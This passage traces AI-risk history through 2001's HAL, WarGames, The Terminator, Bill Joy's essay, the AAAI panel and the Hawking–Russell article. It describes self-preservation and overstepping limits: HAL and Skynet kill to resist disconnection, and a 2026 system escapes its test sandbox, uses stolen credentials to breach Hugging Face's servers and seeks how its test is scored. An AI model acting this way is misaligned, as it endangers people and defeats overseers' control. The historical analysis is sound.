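According to Barnes (2005), in *2001 The Secrets of Kubrick's Classic*, Good was one of 21 scientists interviewed in 1966 for a prologue, all of which Kubrick later cut. Its main purpose was to show that extraterrestrial life was a respectable scientific question, since Kubrick worried that audiences would expect a film about bug-eyed monsters. Good suggested that people might one day communicate by telepathy and that computers might have personality traits. The evidence for any larger role is weaker, and his part in the film is easy to exaggerate. The Guardian's 2009 obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, guesses that he "must have seemed the obvious man" to consult because of his papers,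 and Virginia Tech, where he later taught, guesses that HAL "presumably owed much" to him.

The interview probably came too late to influence HAL's story much, because Kubrick had finished filming the actors by June 1966. In 2005, Good still stood by his remark about personality. He said his Windows 98 computer "tells lies and often forces me to shut down improperly", which would be called neurotic in a human.

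Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described advising Kubrick in a 2011 Web of Stories interview, *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*. Kubrick first came to ask him about computer graphics, then invited him to the studio for about three days. Kubrick wanted to know whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky expected them to have very good voices but doubted that they would understand much of what they said. Kubrick wouldn't tell him the plot, so Minsky knew little about HAL except that the film would have an intelligent machine. Minsky also remembered sketching, on the back of an envelope, the mechanical hands that appear on the ship's small pods in the film. He was recalling events from more than forty years earlier, but he had no obvious reason to play down his influence.

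Kubrick's memos also suggest that he wanted experts mainly for the details. BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’* shows that in September 1965 he asked a colleague to find someone from IBM who could advise on "dialogue and jargon". The following August he asked whether IBM knew that one of the main themes was "a psychotic computer", because he didn't want the company to feel swindled.

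### Why HAL kills

In the film, HAL reports a fault in a component that turns out to be working, and insists that no computer of its kind has ever made an error. The two astronauts who are awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, but it reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole outside the ship, then the three crew members in hibernation, and refuses to let Bowman back in.

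In an interview with Joseph Gelmis in *The Film Director as Superstar*, Kubrick said HAL had "an acute emotional crisis" because it could not face the signs that it was capable of error. He said most advanced computer theorists believed that a machine more intelligent than man and able to learn from experience would inevitably develop emotions such as fear, love, hate and envy, but he didn't name any of these theorists. On this account, HAL kills because of something like wounded pride, and a computer without emotions would not have been dangerous in the same way.

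In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, an essay first published in the 1990s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2020) disputes the claim that HAL couldn't make mistakes. HAL is a heuristic computer, meaning that it uses rules of thumb to avoid examining every possibility, so it may be extremely reliable but can't be infallible. A heuristic chess program, for example, stops following lines of play that look poor, and sometimes one of those contains the winning move.

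Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, gave a different explanation in his novel of the same name. He based the novel on an early prose treatment and an impression of some unedited footage, and it explains much that the film does not. HAL knows the real purpose of the mission and has orders to hide it from Bowman and Poole. The "conflict between truth, and concealment of truth" slowly damages it, and it starts to make mistakes. When the astronauts threaten to disconnect it, HAL decides to defend itself "without rancor but without pity", and then to continue the mission alone, as its emergency orders require.

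This is much closer to the technical worry. The people who sent HAL gave it two instructions it could not satisfy together, apparently without considering what it would do about the conflict. Killing the crew solves the problem in a horribly literal way, because it leaves nobody to deceive. Clarke still describes HAL as a neurotic who can't see his own symptoms and gives it a dread of unconsciousness, though neither is essential to the plot. Dennett, imagining HAL's defence in court, suggests that it might have believed the mission would fail if it were disconnected. A machine with no fear of death could reach the same decision simply to finish its task, through instrumental convergence.

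Kubrick kept some of this in the film. HAL mentions "some extremely odd things about this mission", and later tells Bowman that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. After Bowman disconnects HAL, a recorded briefing reveals that it alone had known the purpose of the voyage. But nobody in the film says that the secrecy caused the killings. According to The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?*, the film's sequel, *2010*, and early drafts of the *2001* script point to the orders to withhold information as the cause. A viewer who has seen only *2001* has to work this out, and can easily conclude that HAL simply went mad.

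### The missing explosion

The film's treatment of shutdown is its strongest link to the researchers' warning. HAL does not reveal its plan until Poole is dead and Bowman is outside the ship. It can easily kill the sleeping astronauts without a robot army because it controls their life support.

Self-improvement, which is central to Good's argument, is absent from *2001*. HAL learns English during an "electronic childhood" in Clarke's novel, but it never redesigns itself or builds a successor. It is no more intelligent at the end of the voyage than at the beginning, so one resourceful astronaut, Bowman, can get back inside the ship and disconnect it one function at a time. The machine Good described in 1970 would have chosen its own operators long before then. The leap beyond human intelligence in *2001* happens to Bowman, whom unseen aliens turn into what Kubrick called "an enhanced being".

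Other writers of the time did use the idea. In lukeprog's summary of D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States and the Soviet Union race to develop superintelligent computers, and one of the computers improves itself until it can take control of the planet. This plot is much closer to what Good feared in 1998 than anything HAL does.

### HAL as a rebel and as a yardstick

Later descriptions of HAL tend to mention its disobedience or madness and leave out its orders. The Guardian's obituary of Good says that HAL "goes rogue", and History of Information calls it "paranoid". BBVA Foundation's *‘2001’ and artificial intelligence* (2018), an article for the film's fiftieth anniversary, says that HAL "rebelled against the human crew". These are only a few examples. The last would almost fit Čapek's robots. It is accurate about what HAL does to the crew but misleading about the novel,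 in which HAL is still trying to carry out the mission when it kills them.

Minsky praised Kubrick's "very sensitive treatment of speculations about the future" in a 2014 interview that the BBVA Foundation published with the article. Computer scientists also measured their progress against HAL. For the book *HAL's Legacy*, which includes Dennett's essay, David Stork compared the film's computer with what real machines could do as the year 2001 approached. When Stork introduced Dennett's essay again in 2020, he wrote that for quite some time the guilty mind to worry about would be that of a power-hungry human using AI, not that of an evil machine, "but who knows?"

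## WarGames and The Terminator: how two films became the usual picture of AI danger

HAL 9000 ran one spaceship, and one astronaut could disconnect it. The computers in *WarGames* (1983) and *The Terminator* (1984) control America's nuclear missiles, because the people in charge decided that a launch should no longer depend on humans.

### What the two machines do

*WarGames* opens with a test in which two missile officers receive what looks like a real order to launch, and one of them can't bring himself to turn his key. In *Is this a game, or is it real?*, a study of the film and its computer screens, Mandel (2021) describes how a computer specialist then explains that other crews failed the same test because "they knew what it meant to turn the key". The specialist proposes giving the job to a computer called the WOPR, which simulates World War III day and night, counts the dead and "looks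 for ways to improve the score".

A teenage hacker, David Lightman, breaks into this computer while looking for games. The program suggests chess, but he picks Global Thermonuclear War. At NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, officers mistake the simulated Soviet missiles on their screens for real ones. When David asks the program whether this is a game or real, it replies, "What's the difference?"

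The WOPR resembles Wiener's war-gaming machine but has a different fault. It fails to detect that its game has become a war, which better information would have corrected. Wiener's machine could detect a real war and still launch because its scoring left out survival, so better information wouldn't make it any safer.

The film also ends more happily than Wiener's argument does. The computer plays noughts and crosses against itself until it finds that neither side can win, then simulates nuclear wars with the same result. It concludes, "The only winning move is not to play." The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* calls this the film's most memorable line. The computer can reach this conclusion only because whoever wrote its rules made survival part of winning, so a war that destroys both sides has no winner.

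Skynet, the computer in *The Terminator*, starts a nuclear war deliberately. In an Associated Press article, *James Cameron tried to warn us*, Kellman and Bahr (2026) quote the fullest account of its history, which comes from the sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991). The government removes human decisions from strategic defence. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet then attacks Russia so that the Russians will strike back at the United States, and three billion people die. Kellman and Bahr mention "self-preservation" but leave out the attempt to switch Skynet off.

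Up to this point Skynet has no body and doesn't need one, because two governments have already built all the weapons it uses. It later makes humanoid machines to hunt the survivors, and sends one back to 1984 to kill the mother of the man who will lead the human resistance. The first film spends nearly all its time on that chase and covers the nuclear war in a few lines of dialogue, so audiences understandably remember the robot better than the computer behind it.

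### WarGames at Camp David

*WarGames*' influence on government is better documented than that of *The Terminator*. President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened, according to the Reagan Library's list of films he saw in office. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, the screenwriter Lawrence Lasker, whose parents were friends of the Reagans and used to have them to dinner, recalls that he arranged the screening by calling Nancy Reagan's office.

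On 8 June Reagan met senior officials and sixteen members of Congress to discuss missiles and arms talks. According to Kaplan's history of cyberwarfare, *Dark Territory*, Reagan put down his index cards and told them the plot of *WarGames*, while some of the legislators suppressed smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey came back a week later and said, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." He had got his answer from Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who dealt with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

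Fifteen months later, on 17 September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on computer security. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) required agencies to secure every system that handled classified information and to protect other sensitive material in proportion to the threat. It also made the director of the NSA the national manager for the security of these systems. Its stated reasons were the rapid growth of information technology and the danger of interception by foreign nations, terrorists and criminals.

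Kaplan writes that Reagan's question "set off" the memos, studies and meetings that led to the directive. In a *New York Times* article quoted in The Loop's *‘WarGames’ and cybersecurity’s debt to a hollywood hack* (2016), he attributes the story to interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. The screening and the directive are on record, and Kaplan's account of the question is detailed, but it is harder to establish how much the question contributed to the directive.

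An early draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) survives in a CIA file with a covering note dated 7 September 1983. According to the note, a small working group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The NSA had prepared a draft that added computers, described there as a significant change of scope, and the NSA's role was already controversial. The government therefore had a policy to revise regardless of the film, and if the film made a difference, it was probably to the timing and the inclusion of computers.

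Neither the draft nor the published text of the directive mentions *WarGames*, but a national security directive would be unlikely to cite a film. The government was also under other pressure to act. In testimony on the directive, the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, referred to calls for new federal guidance and to an April 1984 House subcommittee report on computer security. The film may have contributed to that pressure, since congressional committees were watching clips of it by then.

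Reagan's question was also an old one. In April 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank funded by the Air Force, had warned a conference that anyone who hacked into one part of a computer network could get into the rest. The chief scientist of the ARPANET, the Pentagon network that preceded the internet, asked not to be given a security requirement. He said it would be like requiring the Wright brothers' first aeroplane to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles.

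In 1980 Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, asked Ware whether a teenager could dial into NORAD's computer. Ware said yes, because officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a port open. Three years later, the president asked his generals about the danger that Ware had described in 1967 and later explained to the screenwriters. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls it the "WarGames Effect" when scientific advisers use a frightening film to win support for a cause. Ware doesn't quite fit that description, because the screenwriters approached him.

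WarGames warned of the danger of outsiders breaking into military computers and the danger of letting a computer decide whether to launch missiles. The federal government acted on the first, and both NSDD-145 and the laws that followed dealt with interception and break-ins. The lawyer Kevin Bankston told MEL Magazine that congressional committees watched clips of the film in 1984, while Congress was considering the first federal laws against hacking. Hackcurio, a website on the history of hacking, reports that legislators also screened the film while developing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

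At least one person in the armed forces shared the concern about the second danger. Lasker remembers James Hartinger, the general in charge of NORAD, saying that the Defense Department was always trying to get people "out of the loop" to speed things up, and that he slept well because he was in charge. David Scott Lewis, a hacker on whom the writers partly modelled their hero, believes that *WarGames* put more people back in the loop and made the world safer, but he offers no evidence. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with Reagan, thinks it reinforced the president's wish to be rid of nuclear weapons but denies that any film changed his policy on them. So although *WarGames* is the best-documented case of a film about a dangerous computer affecting policy, that effect mostly concerned hackers.

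Even that effect was limited, because many in Congress thought the directive gave the NSA too much power over civilian computers and passed a bill that took that power away. Kaplan writes that the subject then disappeared from high-level politics for about a dozen years.

### Biden and the Entity

Forty years later, reporters told a similar story about President Joe Biden, though with much less to support it. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI that required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. In the film, a sentient AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it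 with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about."

This shows that Biden saw the film and that a close aide thought it had added to his concern, but it doesn't connect the film with anything in the order. Boak and O'Brien describe months of preparation, including two cabinet discussions and two meetings of the president's science advisers. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second sample, which led him to prioritise labelling AI-made material. In June, a month before the film reached cinemas, he told campaigners in San Francisco to take as long as they needed.

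Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, which is possible but goes beyond what Reed said. The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission* makes a stronger claim, which the June meeting contradicts. Reagan asked his top general a question and got an answer that officials could act on, but nobody has reported that Biden asked for anything because of the Entity.

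### Two useful names

No president is known to have changed a policy because of *The Terminator*, but names from the film have entered military and political speech, as names from *WarGames* never did. This may be partly because *The Terminator* supplies two useful names. People say "Terminator" for an armed machine that chooses its own targets and "Skynet" for a computer system that has escaped control.

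In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking officer in the US armed forces, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum". Kellman and Bahr describe this as the problem of machines that can make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on rules for them. In *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, Reynolds (2023) quotes Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, asking how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines decide faster, even if they decide badly.

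Selva used the film to raise a moral problem, while Work used it to describe a competition that the United States might lose. Reynolds fears that talk like Work's encourages an arms race, since no side wants to be the one without such weapons. The researchers who warn about runaway AI would find this odd, because in the films the country that builds Skynet is among the first to suffer from it.

The film has also frustrated people on both sides of the argument about such weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* criticizes "endless Terminator tropes" and attributes them to activists, though Selva and Work were not activists. General John Shanahan, who wanted the armed forces to adopt AI, had the opposite problem and told Congress that people had to believe the technology was "real and not just science fiction".

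In 2023, a cryptographer complained that half of the people worried about AI safety seemed to have seen *Terminator* too many times. The political scientist Daniel Drezner replied in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that people judge an unfamiliar danger by whatever examples come to mind most easily. There is very little real history of new technologies threatening to end the world, so experts and the public both fall back on films. Drezner was surprised that they didn't do so more often.

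Something similar had happened with computer networks in 1983. The media scholar Stephanie Schulte, quoted in *Meryl Alper on Citations and Elision* (This Cage Is Worms, 2016), found that most Americans learned about the internet from *WarGames* and the news before they had used it. She describes a "media panic" in which every major American news organisation asked officials whether the plot could come true.

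### What the names convey and what they hide

The single word "Skynet" reminds anyone who has seen the second film that people might hand a machine decisions they can't take back, and that trying to switch it off might make things worse. Wiener took several pages and three old tales to explain less, since none of his tales is about a machine that resists being stopped.

The names are least suited to describing ordinary software. Reynolds argues that they draw attention away from the systems that armed forces already use to sort data, analyse intelligence and suggest targets. Kellman and Bahr give the example of Lavender, a program the Israeli army uses to score people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The army says that its analysts check the targets independently with senior officers. When the program became public, someone wrote on Reddit that Skynet had arrived under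 a pleasant name. But a person watching for a rebellious machine could miss the worries about Lavender, which are that its scores may be wrong, that officers may approve them too readily and that nobody will answer for the mistakes.

Some computer scientists think the films mislead people about the larger danger as well. In *Apocalypse Delayed*, a textbook chapter on *Terminator 2*, Curtin quotes Yisong Yue of the California Institute of Technology, who accepts that AI could do a lot of harm but says the way it happens "will not be anything like what's in these movies." Curtin adds that the sequel has made it much harder for experts to give a sober account of the danger. That claim is plausible, but Curtin doesn't test it.

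The comparison partly fits an incident in July 2026. During a security test, an OpenAI system escaped its isolated environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kellman and Bahr report that 22 July became known as "Skynet Day", though they add that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". The name fit the loss of control, since the system had acted in ways its makers did not anticipate.

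The films' picture was misleading about the motive. The independent evaluator METR, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), found that many AI agents had taken part and that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. This is much more like the simulated gardener with a bucket over its head than like a computer at war with humanity. People who expect a machine to hate them or suddenly wake up would not think to look for the danger in a scoring system.

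### Cameron's own warnings

James Cameron, who directed and co-wrote both *Terminator* films, now presents the first as a warning. "I warned you guys in 1984! And you didn't listen," he told the Canadian broadcaster CTV in 2023, as quoted in GamesRadar+'s *James Cameron has the final word on AI*. Kellman and Bahr doubt that he meant it as a warning at the time. By the usual account, the idea came to him in a fever dream and had nothing to do with computer science.

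Cameron's warnings about AI today are more sober than the films. In the same interview he called the use of AI in weapons the biggest danger. He expected an arms race in which each side builds such systems because the other will, and then a war between computers "at a speed humans can no longer intercede", with no way to de-escalate. In 2025 he made the same point to *Rolling Stone*. GeekTyrant's *James Cameron Warns That a Real-Life Terminator-Style AI Apocalypse Could Be Closer* quotes him as fearing a "Terminator-style apocalypse" if people connect AI to weapons, including nuclear defences, where there is very little time to decide. This is Wiener's old worry about speed, and it doesn't depend on a self-aware computer or a robot.

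Cameron does attribute feelings to machines when he discusses how they are built. He told CTV that companies that want to dominate a market are teaching AI greed, and that those who build it for defence are teaching it paranoia. This works well enough as a figure of speech for badly chosen goals, but a listener who takes it literally will again picture a machine that fears and hates. His warnings also concentrate on armed systems, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face while taking a test had no weapons.

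## Bill Joy's essay of 2000 and the AI profession's answer

Wiener and Good had asked scientists to think ahead and work out safeguards, but Bill Joy wanted them to give up some of their research. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large American computer company, and the main designer of an influential version of the Unix operating system. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", the cover story of *Wired* magazine for April 2000, he argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could make humans an endangered species. AI researchers held their own inquiry eight years later and came to a much calmer conclusion.

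### Joy's argument

Joy thought these technologies differed from earlier weapons because their products could copy themselves. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, from the same year, he compares a bomb, which somebody has to build in a factory, with a flu virus, which makes more of itself in the body of each person it infects. A robot that could reproduce, he said, would be almost like a wild species such as the rabbit. If a factory makes one device an hour, it will have made twenty after twenty hours. If a single device instead copies itself every hour, and each copy does the same, there will be more than a million by then, provided they don't run out of materials.

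Joy also worried about who would have these powers. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and expensive plants, so only governments have built them. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to become largely a matter of computing, which would eventually let almost anyone use them. He was less afraid of a James Bond villain than of a normal business venture with a disastrous result nobody had foreseen. Defence would be difficult because it would have to work every time. If each dangerous release has a 99% chance of being caught, the chance of catching a hundred in a row is about 37%.

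Joy therefore proposed "relinquishment", meaning giving up research that was too dangerous. He pointed out that the United States had already given up biological weapons, and he wanted scientists to take something like the doctors' Hippocratic oath.

This argument fits diseases much better than it fits AI. A virus can already reproduce, but a robot would need mines, chip factories and power stations to do so. Joy overlooked these requirements when he wrote that once an intelligent robot exists, "it is only a small step to a robot species". A superintelligence could also be dangerous without reproducing or falling into the hands of a small group. The machine Good described would be as hard for one well-run laboratory to control as for a thousand amateurs.

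### Where Joy found his robots

Joy dated his unease to 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a conference. Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with intelligent machines and welcomed this, gave him part of a forthcoming book. One passage described a society that lets machines make more and more of its decisions because the machines' decisions work better, until people depend on them so heavily that turning them off would be suicide. In the passage's other scenario, people keep control, but only a small elite has it, and that elite may decide it no longer needs everyone else.

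Joy found this persuasive, then turned the page and learned that it came from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. He condemned Kaczynski but thought he had to face the argument. In it, machines gain power without a revolt because people keep handing it to them, much as in Paul Christiano's picture of growing dependence on AI.

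The roboticist Hans Moravec thought robots in a completely free market would bid up the price of energy, materials and land until people could not afford to live. He compared this to the joining of North and South America, when mammals from the north drove nearly all the southern marsupials to extinction.

Joy used fiction mostly to discuss biology. To illustrate how much harm one person might do, he cited Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a disease he designed. Joy also recalled reading Asimov and watching *Star Trek* as a boy, but he took his two main arguments about robots from a terrorist's manifesto and a roboticist's book.

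### The press and the "neo-Luddites"

The *Washington Post* reported the essay on 12 March 2000. In *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, Garreau (2000) found the prediction striking because it came from a man who had invented much of the technology, not from one of its critics. Two days later, the *Globe and Mail*'s *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) opened with "supersmart machines" forcing mankind into extinction and mentioned the diseases only later. In October, a New Jersey paper printed the question "Star Trek or Terminator?" above Dixon's *Our Technological Future* (2000), an article on Joy. Neither *Star Trek* nor *Terminator* describes the slow slide into dependence that Kaczynski wrote about, or Moravec's robots outbidding people for land.

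Many technologists called Joy a Luddite, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Clark (2000), in *Luddites are everywhere!*, a message to a mailing list, called the essay "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and pointed to its sympathy for Kaczynski's ideas. The writer Virginia Postrel attacked it in *Joy, to the World* as a celebrity's "childish manifesto". Joy had made the charge easier to bring by borrowing an argument from Kaczynski, who did want to abolish modern technology. But the label poorly described someone who still worked as a chief scientist, and calling him a Luddite did not answer his point about self-replication.

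Joy soon sounded more moderate. According to Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy advocates common sense, not banning research*, he told a conference later in 2000 that people had misread him and he only wanted a return to common sense. This is hard to reconcile with his essay, which recommended limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Kurzweil's rebuttal was more useful, because he accepted the dangers and said he had helped bring them to Joy's attention. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that giving up whole fields would deprive sick people of treatments and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. For instance, nanotechnologists could agree not to build anything able to reproduce in the wild, or could design devices that must get the instructions for copying themselves from a secure central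 computer. He was also reassured by the limited harm from computer viruses, which he estimated at less than 0.1% of the benefit people got from computers.

Both proposals concern nanotechnology. Kurzweil asked who could be sure that robots more intelligent than people would stay friendly, but he suggested no comparable restriction on building them. Another weakness of the comparison with computer viruses is that engineers improved their defences by studying successful attacks, and they might not get to study one by a superintelligence.

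### Did Joy leave out society?

The best-known reply came from John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) agreed that Joy was not a Luddite but accused him of tunnel vision. They wrote that he saw the technology clearly, but not the governments, courts, protesters and customers who would slow or redirect it.

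Brown and Duguid (2001) expanded the argument a year later in *Don't Count Society Out*. They recall that a physicist in 1940 promised cars powered by nuclear plants the size of a typewriter, and that experts in 1974 expected 4,000 American nuclear power stations by the end of the century. The country had about 100 by then. Genetically modified crops also looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until protests, boycotts and regulators hindered their spread. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the corn was found where it shouldn't have been.

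These examples show that a technology's early momentum is a bad guide to its future, but they are less reassuring about catastrophes. Brown and Duguid count the worried neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl among the people who slowed nuclear power, and those neighbours were worried because reactors had already failed. StarLink's makers paid for a mistake that people could find and clean up. Societies are good at responding to harm they have seen and survived, but Joy was worried about a first accident that nobody could reverse.

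Brown and Duguid answered this, at least for machines that replicate blindly. They argued that such machines would at first be fragile and depend on special surroundings that people control. People could use that control to fight them, just as a computer user can fight a virus by disconnecting from the network. This is a good reply about nanotechnology, but it works less well for an intelligent program, which could run on ordinary computers anywhere and might foresee the disconnection.

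Brown and Duguid wrote that robots could not learn "in any significant way" and that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's language and common sense. Experts at a robotics conference in 2000 rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings on a scale from zero to five, and their collective answer was zero. Yet the main ideas behind today's learning systems already existed. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, from about 2014, Selman dates the core ideas of neural networks to the mid-1980s and explains that they had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Brown and Duguid had warned against assuming that rapid progress will continue, but they mistakenly assumed that slow progress would.

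Brown and Duguid also suggested that warnings like Joy's can be "self-unfulfilling", because people hear them and act. Their example in 2000 was Thomas Malthus, who predicted two centuries earlier that population would outgrow the food supply. In a longer version, they undermined this example by writing that Malthus was wrong because farms became more productive and city families had fewer children, and that his warning mainly helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor. Warnings may still be self-unfulfilling, but only if someone takes them seriously enough to act. Brown and Duguid wanted radically new institutions for this purpose. Joy told Walker much the same, so he disagreed with them less about the remedy than about how much time there was.

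### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz set up a panel to study the long-term effects of AI. He was a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. According to AAAI, it had 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, the philosopher of cognitive science Margaret Boden, and Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team that built a prize-winning driverless car. Almost all were AI researchers. Neither Joy nor Kurzweil was a member. The panel worked in three groups by email and telephone for several months, then met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast.

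In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion or any large-scale loss of control. They observed that the public, novelists and futurists focused on utopia or catastrophe and overlooked more immediate problems. The group that studied these fears suggested telling people that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report gives no reasons beyond remarking that many AI scientists found their field's progress rather disappointing.

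The phrase "overall skepticism" summarized a wide range of opinion among the members. David McAllester, who led the group on control, expected recursive self-improvement, which he called the "AI chain reaction". He told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that it might come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. Fortnow recorded the conversation in his blog post *The Singularity* (2009). Estimates of when AI would reach human level ranged from 20 to 1,000 years, according to *artificial intelligence update 28* (2009), a blog post about *New Scientist*'s coverage.

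The panel doubted the danger but still wanted more research on it. Its members thought it worthwhile to find better ways to understand and verify what complex systems might do, to reduce unexpected behaviour. Some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion", distinguish its forms and work out how likely each one was. This was sensible, but it fits poorly with the advice to reassure the public, since nobody had yet done the work that would show whether the reassurance was justified.

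Most of the other recommendations concerned nearer-term problems. The panel asked for systems that could explain their reasoning and uncertainty, smooth ways of passing control between machines and people, and defences against malicious software that learns about its victims. It also discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system does costly damage, and whether existing law could settle the question.

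Horvitz and Selman had chosen Asilomar partly for its history. Molecular biologists met there in 1975, during a moratorium on some of their own experiments, to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. That moratorium was a temporary version of what Joy had asked for. But Horvitz and Selman wrote that the two meetings had only a sense of responsibility in common, because AI was not moving fast, as biology had been in 1975.

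### "Scientists Fear a Revolt by Killer Robots"

The headlines reversed the panel's conclusion. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page on 26 July 2009 as "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", and Fortnow, who knew several of the panellists, thought it read a bit like bad science fiction. Newser's *Experts Fear Robots Will Outsmart Humans* (2009) had a photograph of an actress in a Swiss musical about robots and asked whether HAL was around the corner, then reported that the researchers thought runaway superintelligence unlikely.

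The London *Times* went further in *Scientists Fear a Revolt by Killer Robots* (Arlidge, 2009), which described a "secret meeting" of scientists so worried that they had discussed limiting their research. It reported that they feared the nightmares of *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *2001* could come true. Well into the article, it reported that the same scientists had dismissed fears of recursive self-improvement as fanciful. The Asilomar meeting was private, but hardly secret by then. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists a 15 July session at which panel members presented their discussions to a large AI conference in Pasadena.

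The reporters had some basis for their stories. The panel had discussed autonomous systems that help to target weapons, and Arlidge's article covers armed drones and criminal software at length. These were worries about people using machines to do harm, but the headline presented them as a machine revolt, as *Time*'s headline had done with Wiener's warning in 1960. The first stories came out before the interim report, which is dated August, so readers could not easily check them against it.

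### What the essay and the panel changed

Joy's essay made the subject respectable enough for a scientific society to discuss. The American Association for the Advancement of Science reprinted it in full in its policy yearbook for 2001, with a special section on the debate, according to Foresight Institute's *AAAS examines impacts of nanotechnology*. But research went ahead in all three fields. There is also little sign that the essay prompted the AAAI panel, since neither the panel's terms of reference nor its interim report mentions Joy. The terms of reference trace the fear of losing control to Good, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, popular films and Asimov, and the interim report names Kurzweil.

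A more direct successor to the panel was a long-term project at Stanford University, which *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces back to it. *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010), by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, disputed the panel's reassurance. He wrote that machines much more intelligent than people would probably arrive within the lifetimes of children already born. Even if the machines remained under control, he added, they might serve only some people, which was also the second half of Kaczynski's argument.

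Selman reported in his slides that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds about the warnings within about five years. He recalled that in 2009 they had thought the warnings were alarmist, partly because the warnings came from outside the field. Then machines began to see and hear, which few had predicted, and progress seemed to be accelerating. Researchers still had not agreed on a plan. Selman thought they might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but he doubted that anyone could restrict the underlying technologies, because the same methods are used in self-driving cars and share trading. He thought it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a second AI to monitor the first.

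## Hawking, Russell and the open letter of 2015

In May 2014, five years after the AAAI panel suggested reassuring the public, The Independent published *Stephen Hawking*, an article warning about AI. The headline names only Hawking, the Cambridge physicist, but he wrote the article with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, was the only computer scientist of the four. In January 2015, he and Hawking were among the first to sign a much milder open letter, which several news sites reported as an effort to save mankind from machines.

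### A warning with a film attached

The article opens with *Transcendence*, a film then in cinemas, in which Johnny Depp plays a dying AI researcher whose wife copies his mind into a computer. The four scientists wrote that the film made it tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction", and that this might be the worst mistake in history. They argued that no physical law prevents particles from computing better than a human brain. A machine that did so could keep improving its own design, as Good had realised in 1965, and might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons nobody understands. They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They compared humanity to someone who learns that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades and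 replies that the lights will be on.

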